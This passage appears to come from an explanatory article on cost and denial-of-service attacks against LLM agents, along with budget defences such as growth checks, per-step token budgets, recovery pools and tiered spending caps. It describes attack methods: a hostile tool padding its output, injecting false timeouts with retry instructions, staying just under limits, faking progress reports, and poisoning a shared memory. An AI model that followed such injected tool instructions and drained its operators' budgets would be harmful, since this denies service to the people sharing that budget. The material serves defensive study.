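- The agent uses tools in more than five consecutive turns, makes more than three tool calls in one turn or makes more than 15 in total.
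- The session has cost more than $0.10.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against three versions of these limits, and every version stopped all 41. The growth check did the most to limit the cost of an attack. Without it, five of the six types of attack cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before another check stopped them.

A recorded attack can't adapt, so the tests also included seven constructed sequences that stayed just below particular limits. One added 9,999 tokens per call. The most expensive cost $0.105 before the checks ended it, exceeding the $0.10 limit because the cost check counts only money already spent. Reserving the money before each call would prevent this.

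The checks were less reliable on legitimate work. In 1,050 harmless scenarios averaging about three turns each, the growth check raised only two false alarms. But the limit of five consecutive turns stopped all 60 legitimate workflows of 8–12 steps. The researchers then changed the rule so that a long chain counted against the agent only if its history was also growing suspiciously. This eliminated all 60 of those interruptions, but the $0.10 cap still stopped seven of the workflows.

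One remedy for a fixed spending cap is to raise an agent's limit as it makes progress. The agent starts with a limit of $0.10, which rises to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, when it still has to give its answer. The application checks the milestones itself because a hostile tool could falsely report progress. In a test with Mistral Small 4, agents completed 22 of 24 legitimate workflows under this rule, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed $0.10 cap. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

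Part of that gap may come from the order of the runs. The fixed cap allowed 4 successes in 12 when it ran first and 9 in 12 when it ran second, with the provider's cache already filled. The researchers also didn't try a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have let through just as many legitimate workflows. Earned money should work better than a fixed cap under attack, because an agent that achieves nothing stops at $0.10, but this test included no attacks.

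### Budgets that a retry cannot renew

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, apply the same idea to every step of a task. Their rule is that neither the agent nor its tools can declare a step finished or grant themselves more tokens. Only the host, the operator's own software, can do either:

1. Before the task starts, the host divides it into a fixed set of steps, which the agent cannot change.
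2. Each step receives one budget, based on what similar tasks used in harmless runs. Retrying or renaming the step doesn't renew it.
3. The host reserves tokens before every model call and checks the business database to see whether the step is really complete. Only then can the steps that depend on it begin.
4. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can draw on a recovery pool. All steps share this pool, which holds 10% of the total budget and allows three attempts per task.

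The budget for a step is

B = 1.02 × max(Y, q)

where Y is the estimated need from the harmless runs and q is the most that the step's first call could use. The estimate aims to cover about 95% of tasks, and the factor of 1.02 adds a small margin. Because tokens can only move between the step budgets, the recovery pool and the record of what the agent has spent, the task can't exceed its total.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 simulated customer-service tasks with three attacks. The first added up to four messages of 128 KiB to the agent's context. The second padded one tool result with up to 512 KiB of repeated text. The third returned up to four false timeouts, each with an instruction to try again. These were the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the strongest level of each attack, compared with an agent that had the same task plan but none of the host's controls:

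| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% with and without the defence |
| Added context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 43% with the defence, 57% without |
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 48% with the defence, 43% without |

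The defence added almost no overhead in normal use. It cut token use by 77% against oversized output but by only 5% against false timeouts, partly because four timeouts had added few tokens to begin with. Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed the same pattern. The three- and five-point differences in completed tasks amount to about four and six tasks, so they may be due to chance, but the 14-point drop under added context is less likely to be.

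A simple limit on the size of tool results might account for much of the 77%, since the defence includes one and Chen and colleagues did not test it separately. The added-context attack was also unusually strong in one respect, because the test presented the hostile text as a message from the user, which someone who controls only a tool couldn't normally do. The method suits tasks such as refunds, where a database shows whether the agent has finished, but no database records whether a research assistant has read enough.

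### When the cap causes the outage

Chen and colleagues also ran their defence without the recovery pool. Averaged over all levels of attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 58% to 21% under added context, from 64% to 23% under oversized output and from 55% to 31% under false timeouts. Without the pool, the strict budgets protected the operator's money by stopping the work, which would serve an attacker who wanted to cause an outage.

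Any hard cap lets an attacker cause an outage by using up the victim's allowance. Lowering the cap reduces the largest possible bill but makes the outage easier to cause.

The outage affects everyone who shares the budget. Suppose Ana's office has 50 employees and allows $100 a day for all their assistants. At the earlier prices, a 40-call chain costs $9.40 without caching, so 11 such chains would use up the budget. With perfect caching, it would take 70. Even if all the chains came from Ana's assistant, her 49 colleagues would lose access to their assistants until the next day.

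| Budget | Effect of an attack through Ana's assistant | Drawback in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a day, shared by everyone | All 50 employees can lose service | One heavy user can crowd out the rest |
| $2 a day for each employee | Only Ana loses service | An employee who needs $5 must stop while others' money goes unused |
| $0.50 for each task | One task stops, and Ana can start another | Long legitimate tasks stop too |

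The office could combine them by guaranteeing each employee $1 a day and putting the other $50 in a common pool, from which nobody can draw more than $3. An attack through Ana's assistant could then cost at most $4 and take 6% of the pool. An attacker would need to reach 17 assistants to empty the pool, and the other 33 employees would still have their guaranteed dollar. A task budget of $0.50 would make Ana's $4 last through at least eight attacked tasks, giving her time to notice that something is wrong.

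This arrangement works because the attack affects only one employee's assistant. If all 50 assistants load the same poisoned memory, each can exhaust its own budget and stop working. The separate budgets still cap the bill at $100, but the office has to find and delete the memory to restore service. Separate budgets also do little to protect a public chatbot that requires no account, because one attacker can pose as many visitors.

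Zhang and colleagues recommend limits at several levels, set by the model provider, the employer, the developer and the user. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit that a higher level has set. Ana could lower the budget for a booking, for example, but neither she nor a tool could raise her employer's daily cap.

How the application responds when it reaches a limit matters as much as the limit itself. The assistant could save its finished steps and ask Ana whether to continue, showing her what it has spent and which tool it keeps calling. If one tool's results caused the growth in consumption, the application could disconnect that tool and leave her mailbox search working. Both responses keep more of the service running than refusing every request until midnight.

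### Correct answers and long tasks

Many operators monitor whether their assistants complete tasks correctly, but a cost attack such as OverThink can leave correctness almost unchanged, so operators may first notice the attack when they see a higher bill.

Checking progress helps only in part. A hostile tool can waste tokens at every step and still return the correct result, so the host treats each step as complete and releases the budget for the next one. Per-step budgets limit the total waste, but they won't expose a tool that uses somewhat more tokens than each step needs.

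To detect that waste, the operator has to compare a task's token use with what it would have been without the attack, which nobody knows for an individual task. The best substitute is the token use of similar tasks, which varies widely. Without any attack, the comparison agent in Chen and colleagues' study used an average of 94,500 tokens on airline tasks and 277,000 on telecom tasks. A single threshold high enough for an average telecom task would let an attacker nearly triple the token use of an average airline task.

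Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task reduces this problem but doesn't solve it for unusual tasks. If a threshold covers 95% of legitimate tasks, a company with 1,000 such tasks a day will interrupt 50 of them. Raising the threshold to cover 99% cuts the interruptions to ten but lets every attacker consume more before reaching it. The longest tasks may also be the ones users care about most, such as rebooking a whole team after a cancelled flight.

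Developers can avoid some of these choices by moving repetitive work from the model to ordinary code. While Ana's booking is pending, code can check the booking's status with the hotel every few minutes and call the model only when the status changes. These checks use no tokens, however long the hotel takes.
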